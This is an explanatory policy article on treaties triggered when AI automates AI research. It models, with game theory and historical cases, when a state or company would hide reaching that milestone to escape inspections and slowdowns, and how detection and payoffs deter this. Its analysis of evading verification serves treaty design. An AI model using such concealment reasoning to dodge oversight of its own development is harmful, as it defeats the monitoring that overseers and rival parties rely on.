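# Hiding that an AI automation milestone has been reached to avoid treaty obligations

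## How a triggered AI agreement works and how silence would defeat it

A triggered AI agreement is a proposed type of treaty whose main obligations take effect only when AI systems reach a stated level of ability, called the trigger. The parties must then do something burdensome, such as admit inspectors or slow down AI development. Several proposals since 2024 use some version of an automation milestone as the trigger. This milestone is a stated level at which AI systems do AI research and development (AI R&D), meaning the design, training and testing of new AI systems, with little or no human help. The crossing is the moment when a state, or a firm under its authority, reaches the milestone.

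No state has signed such an agreement, so claims about how a state might cheat on one are inferences from the wording of the proposals and from what states did under older treaties.

There are decent reasons to tie a treaty to this milestone, and the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, gave two in a 2026 plan on automated AI research. Automation could bring forward dangers that would otherwise arrive much later, such as AI help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and it could leave fewer humans overseeing what the systems do. The milestone may be close. IFP cites leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the main US developers, who expect full automation by 2028. Making the obligations conditional also helps politically, because a government that thinks the danger is remote will expect them never to take effect. Some people disagree about slowing AI down because they expect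 different things from automation, and IFP suggests that a concrete threshold could let them compromise.

### From the milestone to the obligations

In a simple case, two states, A and B, agree that when AI does most of the AI research in either country, both will admit inspectors to their laboratories and data centres and slow further development. Signing places little burden on either state that year. Later, a company in A reaches that point.

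Reaching the automation milestone produces no visible event, unlike a nuclear test, which shakes the ground, or a new missile, which needs a test flight that other countries can track. AI takes over work from people inside a company that was already doing AI research, possibly with the same chips in the same buildings. The company's products may not reveal the change either, since a developer can use a model internally without selling it. IFP warns that automation could widen the gap between the models a leading company runs for itself and the ones the public gets.

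The next step is to measure whether AI systems are doing "most of the AI research." The company holds the records needed to work this out, which show which experiments the AI systems proposed, how much of the code they wrote, and how often a person stepped in. Even an honest company could struggle to put a number on it. The company then has to report to A's government, and A's government has to report to B. The obligations begin only after both reports have been made.

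So B has to take A's word for both the measurement and the report. Inspectors could check whether A has crossed the threshold, but they get in only after A declares that it has. Verification, meaning the methods by which parties gain justified confidence that others are complying, therefore starts too late to establish the one fact that the rest of the agreement depends on. Drafters could start some monitoring at signature or choose a trigger that outsiders can observe, but the basic version of the agreement does neither.

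In a hidden crossing, A knows of the crossing but does not report it, so the obligations never begin. This is an unusual form of covert defection, which means breaking an agreement in secret, because A's breach is that it did not notify B. A has built nothing the agreement forbids, and everything its laboratories did up to that day was lawful. Inspectors would therefore find no banned object. To prove the breach, B would need evidence of what A knew, such as an internal test result or a briefing to a minister.

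How serious the breach is depends on how the agreement is drafted. If the obligations start when A crosses the milestone, A has legally owed inspections and a slowdown since that day, even if no one else knows. If they start when A declares the crossing, A has broken at most a duty to report, and arguably nothing if the agreement contains no such duty. In practice B is in the same position either way, because no inspectors come and A does not slow down.

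A only has to hide the crossing for the lead window, the time a state needs to turn a hidden crossing into an advantage that others can no longer undo. The detection probability is the chance that other parties discover the crossing before that window closes. Nobody knows how long the window would be. One projection comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that wants a halt to the development of superhuman AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) says that AI systems doing AI research may produce substantially superhuman AI within "months or a few years". If the low end is right, an investigation that takes a year would end too late to help B.

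### What a hidden crossing is not

Three other things A might do, or fail to do, would also leave B without the slowdown it bargained for.

A could run a secret programme at an undeclared site, meaning a facility that it keeps hidden from the other parties, but it would have to conceal buildings, chips, electricity use and staff. A can hide a crossing without concealing any of these, because the crossing can happen at a declared site, a laboratory or data centre that the other parties know of and may monitor. B may even have satellite photographs of it. A could also do both, by moving its automated research to a secret site once the results became promising, but the evidence that would reveal the second site is different from the evidence that would show that A had failed to report the crossing.

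Open withdrawal means publicly leaving an agreement or refusing its obligations, lawfully or not. For example, A announces that it will not admit the inspectors, whether or not its laboratories have reached the milestone. B loses the agreement but knows that A is not complying, and can respond with sanctions or a faster programme of its own.

The company may also cross the threshold without anyone in A realising, perhaps because the definition was vague or because nobody ran the right test. This leaves B as badly off as concealment would, but A has hidden nothing, and better measurement would help more than punishment. In another case, A's officials suspect a crossing and decide not to look. Unless the agreement obliges them to measure, they can truthfully keep saying that they do not know. B can also raise a false alarm by accusing A of a breach when A has not crossed.

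The crossing happens in a company, which may hide it from A's government, so A is not the single actor assumed so far. The company has an obvious motive, since the slowdown would affect it first. Strictly, this is not a hidden crossing, because the state does not know about it. A's diplomats would sincerely deny the crossing, and B could not tell their mistake from a lie. IFP describes policymakers as "poorly equipped to measure, understand, and forecast" the pace of automation, so it is quite plausible that a government would not know. The think tank's remedies for the United States include laws requiring companies to disclose how they manage the risks of automated research and to report incidents, along with protection for whistleblowers.

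### If-then commitments and the proposals that followed

The idea grew out of promises that AI companies made about their own models. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Karnofsky (2024) described these as if-then commitments: if an AI model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and if necessary the developer delays the model until they are. Capability X is a tripwire, which serves the same purpose as a trigger. Karnofsky proposed six tripwires. Most concern weapons, hacking or persuasion, and one is the ability to automate AI R&D or speed it up dramatically.

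By December 2024 Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published fairly detailed frameworks of this kind, and sixteen companies had said they would produce something similar. In these frameworks the company builds and runs the test, reads the result and decides what it must do next. Karnofsky wanted better tests, and proposed "limit evals", the hardest tests of a capability that anyone could practically run. A model that passes one may still lack the dangerous capability, but the developer should act as if it probably has it. That rule is sensible for a developer that wants to know what its model can do, but it does nothing about one that skips the test or hides the score. Karnofsky acknowledged that the paper dealt with where to put the tripwires and left aside enforcement, transparency and accountability, which are most of the problem between rival states.

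The idea returned in 2026 as "pacing". In July, by IFP's count, over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to pace automated AI development. IFP found the word vague and recast it as an if-then rule. The government would specify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks, and set thresholds. When a company exceeded one, incentives would push it to shift chips and staff towards spreading existing AI more widely, or towards research that makes further automation safer. This is much softer than the bargain between A and B because it mandates no halt, and IFP thinks AI could still improve much faster under it than it does today. Internationally, IFP mostly wants preparation: a data centre that outsiders can fully verify, ways for US intelligence agencies to monitor AI computing unilaterally,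 and joint guidelines with China.

The proposal closest to the example of A and B appears in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026), a *Fortune* article by a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority. Wagman argues that the two countries should agree in advance when to brake instead of looking for a speed limit. They would settle on warning signs, and would slow or pause specified development steps when those signs showed AI nearing a dangerous capability faster than safeguards could keep up. The proposed signs include rapid growth in how much AI research AI does by itself and an unusual rise in the use of computing power. The first is easier to hide, because only the developer sees how its research gets done, while a rival might spot a surge in computing from outside. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible and asks that cheating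 be detectable enough, and its consequences serious enough, to make compliance the rational choice. He does not specify how detectable it must be.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that every frontier developer give outside evaluators the sort of continuing access that employees have, much as bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks, and committed Anthropic to doing so. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, outlines legislation with five elements, including embedded evaluators and speed limits to prevent "full recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build their own successors. The plan includes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. Because a much stronger model triggers the wait, a company that understated its new model's abilities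 would escape it. Embedded evaluators make that harder. But the outline is for domestic law. In the September essay, Amodei asks democracies to attempt coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible and to take the difficulty of verifying compliance seriously. That is reasonable, but it does not yet provide a mechanism for verification.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is a standing ban, led by the United States and China, that would bind from the start, with no trigger. It aims to stop progress before anyone builds AI that could automate AI research. States would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps used to train a model) and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. They would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. An H100-equivalent is the computing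 capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip, and 16 of those chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. To find the chips, governments would combine supply-chain records, power monitoring, intelligence work, whistleblowers and challenge inspections, which one party can demand of another.

Scher and colleagues worry a great deal about secret projects, but a cheat under their treaty has to hide objects, while a cheat under a triggered agreement hides a fact about objects that everyone may already know of. A party that breaks a standing ban gets ahead while the others hold still. If A hides its crossing, B can still develop at full speed but loses the warning. The ban's drawback is that it restricts development immediately. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, was at about four times the prohibited level of training, and they concede that the political will for such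 a treaty does not exist. A triggered agreement is easier to sign because little happens until later, but that delay also lets a party easily defeat it by saying nothing.

### What the United States and China have agreed

As of early December 2026, the two governments have agreed to talk and to warn each other when something goes wrong, but they have announced nothing like the bargain between A and B.

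At a summit in Beijing in May, the US and China agreed to a new round of talks on AI safety (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). On 20 September the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed an incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York, and kept export controls on AI chips out of the discussion (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). President Xi Jinping then made a state visit to Washington, after which both governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with an exchange due in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The summit produced "no major breakthroughs", according to an Associated Press report (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). President Trump showed little interest at the time in further guardrails because he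 feared giving up the American lead (ChinaTechNews, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*).

Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, classes the dialogue and the channel from the September outcome as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other, and not as arms control. They do not restrain AI development in either country and have no enforcement or verification.

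Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and for AI to stay under human control, but it mentions no specific commitment. Neither account makes clear whether the exchange on AI was a separate session, and neither mentions inspections, a slowdown or a milestone for automated research.

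The incident channel has the same weakness as the agreement between A and B, on a smaller scale, because the country where the incident happens decides whether to send the alert. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. And if a company's AI quietly took over most of its research, that would not be an incident in the ordinary sense of the word. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

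## The choice between complying, withdrawing openly and hiding

Suppose officials in A learn that AI systems now do most of their leading company's research, which means A has reached the milestone. They can report this and accept the inspectors and the slowdown, announce that A refuses to accept them, or say nothing. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others do, offers a simple way to compare these options.

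### Four payoffs and a probability

Each outcome has a numerical value to A's government, which counts security, money, the risk of catastrophe and anything else it cares about. Complying is worth C and withdrawing openly is worth W. Hiding is worth H if nobody finds out before the lead window closes, and X if somebody does. The detection probability is p.

On average, hiding is worth

(1 − p) × H + p × X

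and A does best by hiding when this is more than both C and W. Rearranged, the condition is

p < (H − M) / (H − X)

where M is the larger of C and W. The top of the fraction is what a successful secret adds to A's best honest option. The bottom is how far A falls if the secret comes out. When the possible gain is small and the fall is large, even a modest chance of detection is enough to deter.

A's choice depends on what its officials believe p to be. If B has an excellent source inside the company and A does not know, the source may expose the crossing but will not deter it. The formula also assumes that A cares only about the average outcome, but a real government might be more cautious or more desperate.

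Open withdrawal makes sense only if A's payoff from being caught hiding (X) is lower than its payoff from withdrawing (W). Otherwise, A could always hide the milestone first and withdraw later, so hiding would be better than withdrawing at any detection probability below 100%.

### What hiding buys and what it costs

If A withdraws openly, B can respond at once and has no reason to keep complying with the treaty. If A instead hides that it has crossed the milestone, B still intends to report its own crossing and slow down, and it keeps providing whatever A received for signing, such as trade or shared safety research.

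Hiding also keeps inspectors out. So does withdrawal, but withdrawal gives B's intelligence agencies an obvious target, and B may demand access as a condition of lifting sanctions. Finally, hiding delays B's response. If the lead window is twelve months and B discovers the crossing in month nine, B has three months to respond instead of the twelve it would have had after an open withdrawal.

Under the example agreement, both countries must admit inspectors once either reaches the milestone, so if B reaches it and honestly declares it, A has to open its laboratories too. Hiding therefore helps A only if it can gain a lasting advantage before then, which may be difficult if B is a few months behind.

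Secrecy also slows the work. Fewer people can know the results, and the company may have to keep its best systems away from customers and outside evaluators. The company still has to control what its staff say, even at a declared site, where nobody has to conceal a building. A also gives up whatever it could have gained by publicising the capability.

Getting caught is likely to be worse for A than withdrawing openly, because A will have deceived its partner as well as refused to slow down. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, point out that the discovery of one secret data centre would raise the question of how many others exist. They suggest that a party caught cheating could win back some trust by accepting more intrusive inspections for a time, but A hid the crossing partly to avoid inspections.

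### A worked example

The numbers here are purely illustrative. Undetected hiding is worth 80 to A, getting caught is worth 0, and open withdrawal is worth 40.

If compliance is worth 50 to A, it is worth more than withdrawal, so A compares hiding with complying. A hides when the detection probability is below (80 − 50) / 80, or 0.375, and complies when it is above.

If compliance is worth only 30, A's best honest option is to withdraw. The threshold becomes (80 − 40) / 80, or 0.5. A hides below it and withdraws openly above it.

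| Detection probability | Average value of hiding | A's choice if complying is worth 50 | A's choice if complying is worth 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 64 | Hide | Hide |
| 0.4 | 48 | Comply | Hide |
| 0.6 | 32 | Comply | Withdraw openly |

Better detection therefore leads a party to comply only if it prefers complying to withdrawing. If compliance is worth 30 to the other party, B could have perfect detection and still get no inspectors and no slowdown, because the other party would withdraw. B would at least know that it had withdrawn, which has some value, but B joined the treaty to get inspections and a slowdown.

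Making withdrawal more painful can lead a party to hide instead of comply. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States must be ready to use threats to get a mutual deal. In the example, suppose such a threat cuts the value of withdrawal from 40 to 20 while compliance stays at 30. Compliance is now the best honest option, but the detection probability below which hiding is the best choice rises from 0.5 to 0.625. If the detection probability is 0.55, the threat turns an open withdrawal into a hidden crossing, which is worse for B.

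Raising the value of compliance does not have this side effect. Increasing it from 30 to 50 makes compliance better than withdrawal and also lowers the threshold for hiding to 0.375. Aarne and Petrie make the related suggestion that the country behind could offer the leading country concessions to join an agreement in the first place, although someone would have to bear the burden of those concessions.

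The drawbacks of working in secret can deter hiding as much as a large penalty. If compliance is still worth 50 to A, but secrecy cuts the value of successful hiding from 80 to 65, the chance of detection above which A does better by complying falls from 0.375 to about 0.23. To get the same effect from punishment alone, B would have to lower the value of getting caught from 0 to −50. The penalty has to be this large because it applies only if B detects the crossing, whereas secrecy slows A's work either way.

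### Where the payoffs might come from

Nobody can look up these values, but Aarne and Petrie derive a version of them from beliefs about an AI race. Their report is about chips with a built-in security processor that could prove how the chips had been used. In an appendix, they analyze when two rival powers would stick to an agreement based on such chips. In their analysis, if one side secretly breaks the agreement and the other finds out, both abandon it and race.

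They set the value of continued cooperation at 1, and of losing the race or suffering a catastrophe at 0. Cooperation is stable if

U × (1 − D) × V < 1

where U is the value of winning, D is the probability that the race ends in catastrophe, and V is the probability that the first side to cheat wins. Detection enters through V. If the other side finds out almost at once, V stays close to 0.5, and if it takes a long time V may be much higher.

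Aarne and Petrie's example assumes that winning is worth 1.5 and that the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent. Cheating is then worthwhile only if the cheat has at least a 74 percent chance of winning. If timely detection restores an even race and an undetected cheat always wins, deterrence requires detecting cheating about 52 percent of the time. If winning were worth 2, the required detection rate would be about 89 percent. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge this sensitivity, which is severe because it is hard to see how anyone could establish whether a government values winning at 1.5 or at 2.

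A high enough risk of catastrophe makes cheating unattractive however good the odds of winning are. Under the paper's condition, this happens once the risk, D, exceeds 1 − 1/U, where U is the value of winning. If U is 1.5, the threshold is one third. (The paper prints the threshold as 1/U, which does not follow from its condition.) The paper concedes that a state with an overwhelming lead could use some of that lead to improve safety, which would make cheating tempting again. It also counts defeat by a rival as no better than catastrophe, although most governments would presumably prefer defeat.

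### Detection takes time

So far p has been a single number, but detection takes time and has to finish before the lead window closes. *Agreements Have a Clock*, by the Texas A&M University economist Gan (2026), models this with a leading country and a follower that have both paused frontier development under a monitored agreement. Either can secretly resume, which Gan calls a breakout. Gan's "response window", the time the other country has to respond, corresponds to the lead window here.

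Monitoring in the model turns up evidence of a breakout at random moments, at an average rate of m findings per month. If the window lasts w months, the chance of at least one finding within it is

1 − e^(−mw)

where e is about 2.718. Doubling the rate of findings has the same effect as doubling the window. Neither ever brings the chance to exactly 1.

The payoffs assume that survival is worth 1 to each country and strategic control another 4, which the two split evenly unless one breaks out successfully. The risk of catastrophe is 10 percent if both hold back, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Development subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff and pausing subtracts 0.2. Mutual restraint is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2, or 2.5. A successful breakout is worth 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8, or 3.2, an open race is worth 1.0, and waiting while the rival advances is worth 0.6.

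The game makes several simplifying assumptions. Every finding is true and public, so there are no false alarms. A country that breaks out cannot later stop. If the other country finds out in time, it can restart at once, and both then get the open-race payoff of 1.0. Each country also pays 27 times m in advance for monitoring.

At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to catch up with the frozen leader. Deterring it takes about 0.032 findings per month, or one about every 31 months on average. The chance of a finding within those 12 months is only about 32 percent.

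This can deter the follower because it would lose more from a failed breakout than it would gain from a successful one. Compared with cooperating, which is worth 2.5, a successful breakout is 0.7 better and a failed one is 1.5 worse. At a 32 percent chance of failure, a breakout is also worth about 2.5 on average.

But a country that attempted a breakout anyway would succeed about 68 percent of the time. The monitoring removes the incentive for a government with exactly these payoffs, but offers little protection against one that is more reckless or has misjudged the odds. Cutting the success rate to 10 percent would take about 0.19 findings per month, six times as many. Neither country would accept more than about 0.056, because restraint is worth only 1.5 more to each than a race, and monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27 for every finding per month. Even at 0.056, a breakout at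 the start of the pause would succeed about half the time.

### Why the agreement has a clock

Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months during the pause. A follower that breaks out later therefore has more chips and catches up with the frozen leader in less time, even though the visible gap between the two countries has not changed. The catch-up times and required rates in the table are Gan's. The last column applies the detection formula to monitoring that never improves on its starting rate.

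| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Findings per month needed to deter | Chance of timely detection at the starting rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 32% |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 28% |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 24% |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 20% |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 17% |

By month 24, the rate needed to deter is above the 0.056 that the countries will pay for. The two rates are equal at month 18.9, when the window is down to 6.89 months. After that, cooperation is no longer worthwhile, even though adequate monitoring is still technically possible.

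The date when cooperation ends depends heavily on the inputs. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation lasts until month 31.8, and if it costs twice as much, the agreement cannot start. The date falls to month 10.9 if computing power doubles every three months instead of six, or if the leader needs two months to restart its programme after a finding. If both countries verifiably do the same amount of safety research, cooperation is worth more to them and lasts until month 25.5.

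Closely matched rivals have less time. A follower six months behind but with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, and no agreement could begin at the baseline cost. This weakens the prospects for a deal between the United States and China, to the extent that the two are close.

### What the 32 percent rests on

Gan's result fits the formula for hiding given earlier, with H at 3.2, C at 2.5, and both X and W at 1.0. The threshold is (3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1.0), or 0.32. It depends only on the chosen payoffs. The 12-month window and the growth of computing power determine how much monitoring is needed to reach it. Gan acknowledges that "no evidence guides" the values placed on survival and control.

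Doubling the value of control from 4 to 8, with everything else unchanged, raises the required detection probability from 32 to 50 percent. Halving it to 2 removes the requirement, because a breakout is then worth no more than cooperation even if nobody ever detects it. The result therefore depends heavily on how much a government values dominance, which outsiders can hardly measure.

The payoff for getting caught is also questionable. In Gan's game, a country caught cheating gets the same payoff, 1.0, as one that never signed, so there is no added penalty for deception. If the payoff for getting caught were 0, a 22 percent chance of detection would be enough to deter cheating. Gan also assumes that restraint has a higher payoff than an open race before monitoring costs are subtracted. This rules out the most pessimistic case in the worked example, where a state prefers to withdraw.

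Gan also assumes that a breakout succeeds once the follower overtakes the frozen leader. In the same simulation, though, a leader that restarted after the full 36-month pause would still be first to reach AI that surpasses human experts in every field, at month 39.6. The breakout is decisive only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, perhaps because the follower can use it before the leader catches up.

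Fear of catastrophe makes restraint more attractive, but it can also make the threat of punishment not credible. When Gan replaces the mild risks in the model's payoffs with those of the scenario the model is based on, in which a race ends in catastrophe 80 percent of the time, the leader would rather let the follower go ahead than restart and join the race. The follower can work this out, so the leader's threat to restart is empty and no amount of monitoring deters the follower. Safety research during the pause makes a race more survivable, and the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months. At the baseline price of monitoring, cooperation holds only from then until month 10.4.

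All of this concerns cheating on a pause that has already begun and is being monitored. A hidden crossing happens earlier, when no inspectors are working under a basic triggered agreement and the rate of findings may be very low. At a tenth of Gan's starting rate, the chance of detection over 12 months would be under 4 percent, well below every threshold above except the zero that applies when cheating gains nothing. How often outsiders would actually find out is an empirical question. B is also still developing at full speed, so A has to outpace it to gain a lead, and month 18.9 does not apply directly. The reason for the clock probably still applies, because the more computing power A has when it crosses, the faster its automated research can go and the less time B has to notice.

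### When restraint is rational

Some writers think states are much less likely to want to cheat. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, published by *Just Security* in November, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. Whether that rules out a hidden crossing depends on how complying (C) compares with hiding (H).

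If mutual restraint is worth more than even a successful secret breakout (C > H), hiding is never the better choice, however unlikely detection is. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together or a rabbit each alone. Both prefer the stag, but neither wants to wait for it while the other chases rabbits. If H > C, the situation is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by cheating whatever the other does. Restraint can still be rational in that case, but only because cheating might be detected.

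Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the think tank RAND, work out where the line falls. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can replace human thinking in most economically and militarily important tasks. Two countries each choose a cautious or an accelerated programme. If both choose the same, each has an even chance of getting there first, and if only one is cautious its chance drops to x. Acceleration by either imposes a shared cost on both, which stands for the risk of disaster. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if

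(0.5 − x) × (value of coming first − value of coming second) > shared cost

and in a coordination game, which works like the stag hunt, if the shared cost is larger. For illustration, suppose coming first is worth 100 more than coming second and a cautious country facing an accelerating one has a 20 percent chance of winning. Accelerating alone then gains 30. Caution is stable if both governments put the shared cost above 30, and not otherwise.

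Writers on AI disagree about which side of this line the world is on. In Fortune, Babic and Wong (2026) think competition over AI looks more like a stag hunt, partly because both countries gain from preventing mistakes such as an escalation based on an exaggerated threat. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) starts with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, in which cooperation gives the highest economic growth but the dominant outcome is that each sabotages the other. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) stress how much AI could add to a state's power, which is a reason to think H is large.

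The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* argues that states will race even when they understand the danger, because everyone shares the risk of extinction while only the winner gets the prize. This reasoning is incomplete, because a country that accelerates also bears that risk, and a large enough risk is a reason to stop. The argument is much stronger when a government believes its rival is racing anyway. In the model by Abraham and colleagues, both countries then face the shared risk whatever the second one does, so the second one may as well accelerate.

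Verification is still necessary when the payoffs form a stag hunt. Wagman holds that restraint is rational only if each side is sufficiently confident that the other is constrained too. If a state gains more from complying than from hiding (C > H), verification has to reassure it that others are complying. If it gains more from hiding (H > C), verification has to deter it, which requires a detection probability above the threshold. Martin and Kelly's *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026) maintains that constraints on frontier development can be verified and independently audited. If so, their case for restraint might hold even where a state would otherwise gain by cheating, but a basic triggered agreement would have to start the audits before the milestone is reached.

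States also deal with each other repeatedly, so fear of losing future cooperation can deter them from cheating now. Abraham and colleagues also model this, with some chance in each round that AGI arrives and ends the game. Cooperation is easier to sustain when that chance is low, provided states benefit more from cooperation than from mutual acceleration in the meantime. A state that has just reached the automation milestone may reasonably think AGI is close, which makes the loss of future cooperation a weaker deterrent. The deterrent also depends on the other side noticing the breach.

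## Reasons to announce a crossing instead of hiding it

If automated research makes A much stronger, A may want B to know, because a capability can't impress or deter anyone who hasn't heard of it. States often show off weapons they could have hidden. The payoff comparison so far doesn't account for this, since it treats a well-kept secret as a gain for A.

### When states reveal secret capabilities

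The political scientists Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long study what they call clandestine capabilities, which depend on the other side's ignorance. For example, a method of disabling enemy missiles through a software flaw may stop working entirely once the enemy finds and fixes the flaw, whereas a new tank still works after the enemy has read about it. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long 2017) describes the dilemma this creates for the owner. A secret capability deters nobody, but the rival will probably not believe an unsupported claim to have it, and a convincing demonstration may teach the rival how to defend itself.

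Most earlier scholars thought states had little reason to reveal secret capabilities. Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal*, argue that revealing one can benefit a state during a long peacetime rivalry, depending largely on the capability's uniqueness (whether the state has other ways to do the same job) and on how quickly and cheaply the rival could respond. A state can reveal a capability at little risk if it has substitutes and its rival is slow to respond, but should keep it secret if it has no substitute and the rival can easily fix the weakness. Mixed cases are harder to predict.

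Their 2017 essay gives an example of each extreme. According to East German intelligence sources, the United States developed a programme called Canopy Wing in the early 1980s to disrupt Soviet command systems, including those for nuclear forces. The programme would have been very valuable in a war, but the Soviets could have fixed the weakness fairly easily if they had learned of it, so Washington said nothing. In 1983, after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner, the United States published its intercepts of Soviet air-defence communications, which revealed that it could listen in. That ability was useful but hardly unique, and the Soviets would have found it expensive to change their procedures. Publishing the intercepts also exposed Soviet lies about the shooting.

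On International Security's 2021 podcast *Concealing and revealing clandestine military capabilities*, Long said that revealing a capability is most useful in peacetime, when the owner can lock in a political gain. A state in a major war will simply use the capability. In a crisis, revealing it may make the rival back down, but the rival can then fix the weakness and return two years later. Jensen, Atalan and Mutlu, in *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, see more use for revelation in crises, where it can replace military action, make brinkmanship less risky or compensate for weakness on the battlefield.

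Green and Long's main case is the American effort to track Soviet submarines carrying nuclear missiles. In the 1960s, this tracking gave the United States a warning of Soviet plans for war that it could hardly get any other way. The United States also thought the Soviets could easily make their submarines harder to find, so it kept the capability secret. Then a spy ring led by John Walker in the US Navy revealed it to the Soviets, who built longer-range missiles and kept the submarines closer to home, where their own forces could protect them. The Americans needed years to regain some of the capability they had lost.

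By the 1980s they were talking about it openly, even in testimony to Congress. They had become confident that the Soviets, no matter how much they learned, would struggle to build quiet submarines. A former policymaker told the two researchers that the aim was to "show the Soviets the mountain", meaning American military and industrial strength, and convince them it was too high to climb.

This is decent evidence for the theory, because the same government made opposite choices about the same rival as it changed its view of how that rival would likely respond. But it is only one case, and Long's opinion that the disclosures worked is a judgement about Soviet thinking. The theory also leaves out leaks. Long told International Security that he and Green had never found a satisfactory way to include a state's ability to protect its secrets, even though a leak exposed the secret in their main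 case.

### How far the theory fits automated research

Automated research is more like the tank than like Canopy Wing. It does not exploit a weakness in B, so A's systems will keep designing better AI whether or not B knows about them. In this respect, A has less need for secrecy than the owner of a clandestine capability.

B can still respond, for example by putting more chips into its own research or trying to steal A's models, but those responses take time. The triggered agreement adds a much faster response, because A's announcement starts the slowdown. Automated research is also hard to replace, since A has no other way to do research at that speed. Green and Long's two conditions therefore imply that A should hide the crossing.

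States can sometimes avoid choosing between announcing and hiding a capability by showing what it does but not how it works. The United States apparently did this with stealth aircraft in the 1980s, when it let the Soviets learn that stealth worked but fed them misleading technical information. In 1988 the CIA still had no evidence of a Soviet system to counter stealth. Holmes (2020), reviewing Green and Long's article in *Article Review 145*, recommends the same approach for naval weapons. This approach does not help A, because the fact of the crossing alone activates the obligations.

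However, A can hide the crossing and still reveal the results. Automated research would impress B mainly through its products, such as better cyberweapons, and A could reveal those after the lead window had closed. A would then get most of the deterrent benefit without giving B the warning that the agreement was meant to provide.

Revealing a capability can also help others acquire it. Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020) discuss this risk, called technological diffusion, in *Correspondence*, an exchange with Green and Long. For automated research, it may matter more than the risk of countermeasures. B cannot switch off A's research, but it can copy the approach, and learning that the approach works would help B decide where to spend its money. The news is less useful if B already expects automation to succeed, as leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly do.

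A has one strong reason to announce that has no equivalent in the submarine case. A crossing by either country binds both, so A can announce its own to make B slow down while B is still behind, which offers a direct way to lock in its lead. Announcing would appeal most to a government that fears the race more than it values a bigger lead, or that expects B to catch up soon anyway. It would appeal less if A doubted that B would comply, or expected its lead to shrink during the slowdown, as in Gan's model.

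### The Soviet atomic test of 1949

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949 in Kazakhstan and did not announce it. No agreement required an announcement, but the test is still a case of a state reaching a major technical milestone and trying to hide it from its rival.

The Soviet Union's attempt to hide its first atomic test in 1949 failed within days. On 3 September, an American weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska picked up radioactive debris in its filters (Burr, 2009). The detection system had raised 111 earlier alerts, all caused by natural events. On 9 September, the CIA's director reported "an abnormal radio-active contamination" in the North Pacific to President Truman, in a document later highlighted by Foreign Policy. After more flights, laboratory analysis and secret consultations with Britain, Truman (1949) announced the explosion on 23 September and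 repeated the American call for enforceable international control of atomic energy.

Burr, citing the historian David Holloway, explains that Moscow kept quiet about its test because Soviet leaders did not want to give the United States a reason to speed up its own nuclear work. They also did not know that Washington had a system for detecting tests. In terms of the payoff model, they badly underestimated the probability of detection, so American monitoring exposed the test but did not deter them from hiding it.

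Soviet leaders were right to worry about how the United States would react to their first atomic test. Its discovery helped prompt NSC 68, a US government report of April 1950 that called for massive military spending. The Soviet Union was poorly placed to compete, since it had only a handful of deliverable bombs by the end of 1951 and did not produce them in quantity until 1953. Several years of secrecy would have helped it, but the test stayed secret for only 25 days.

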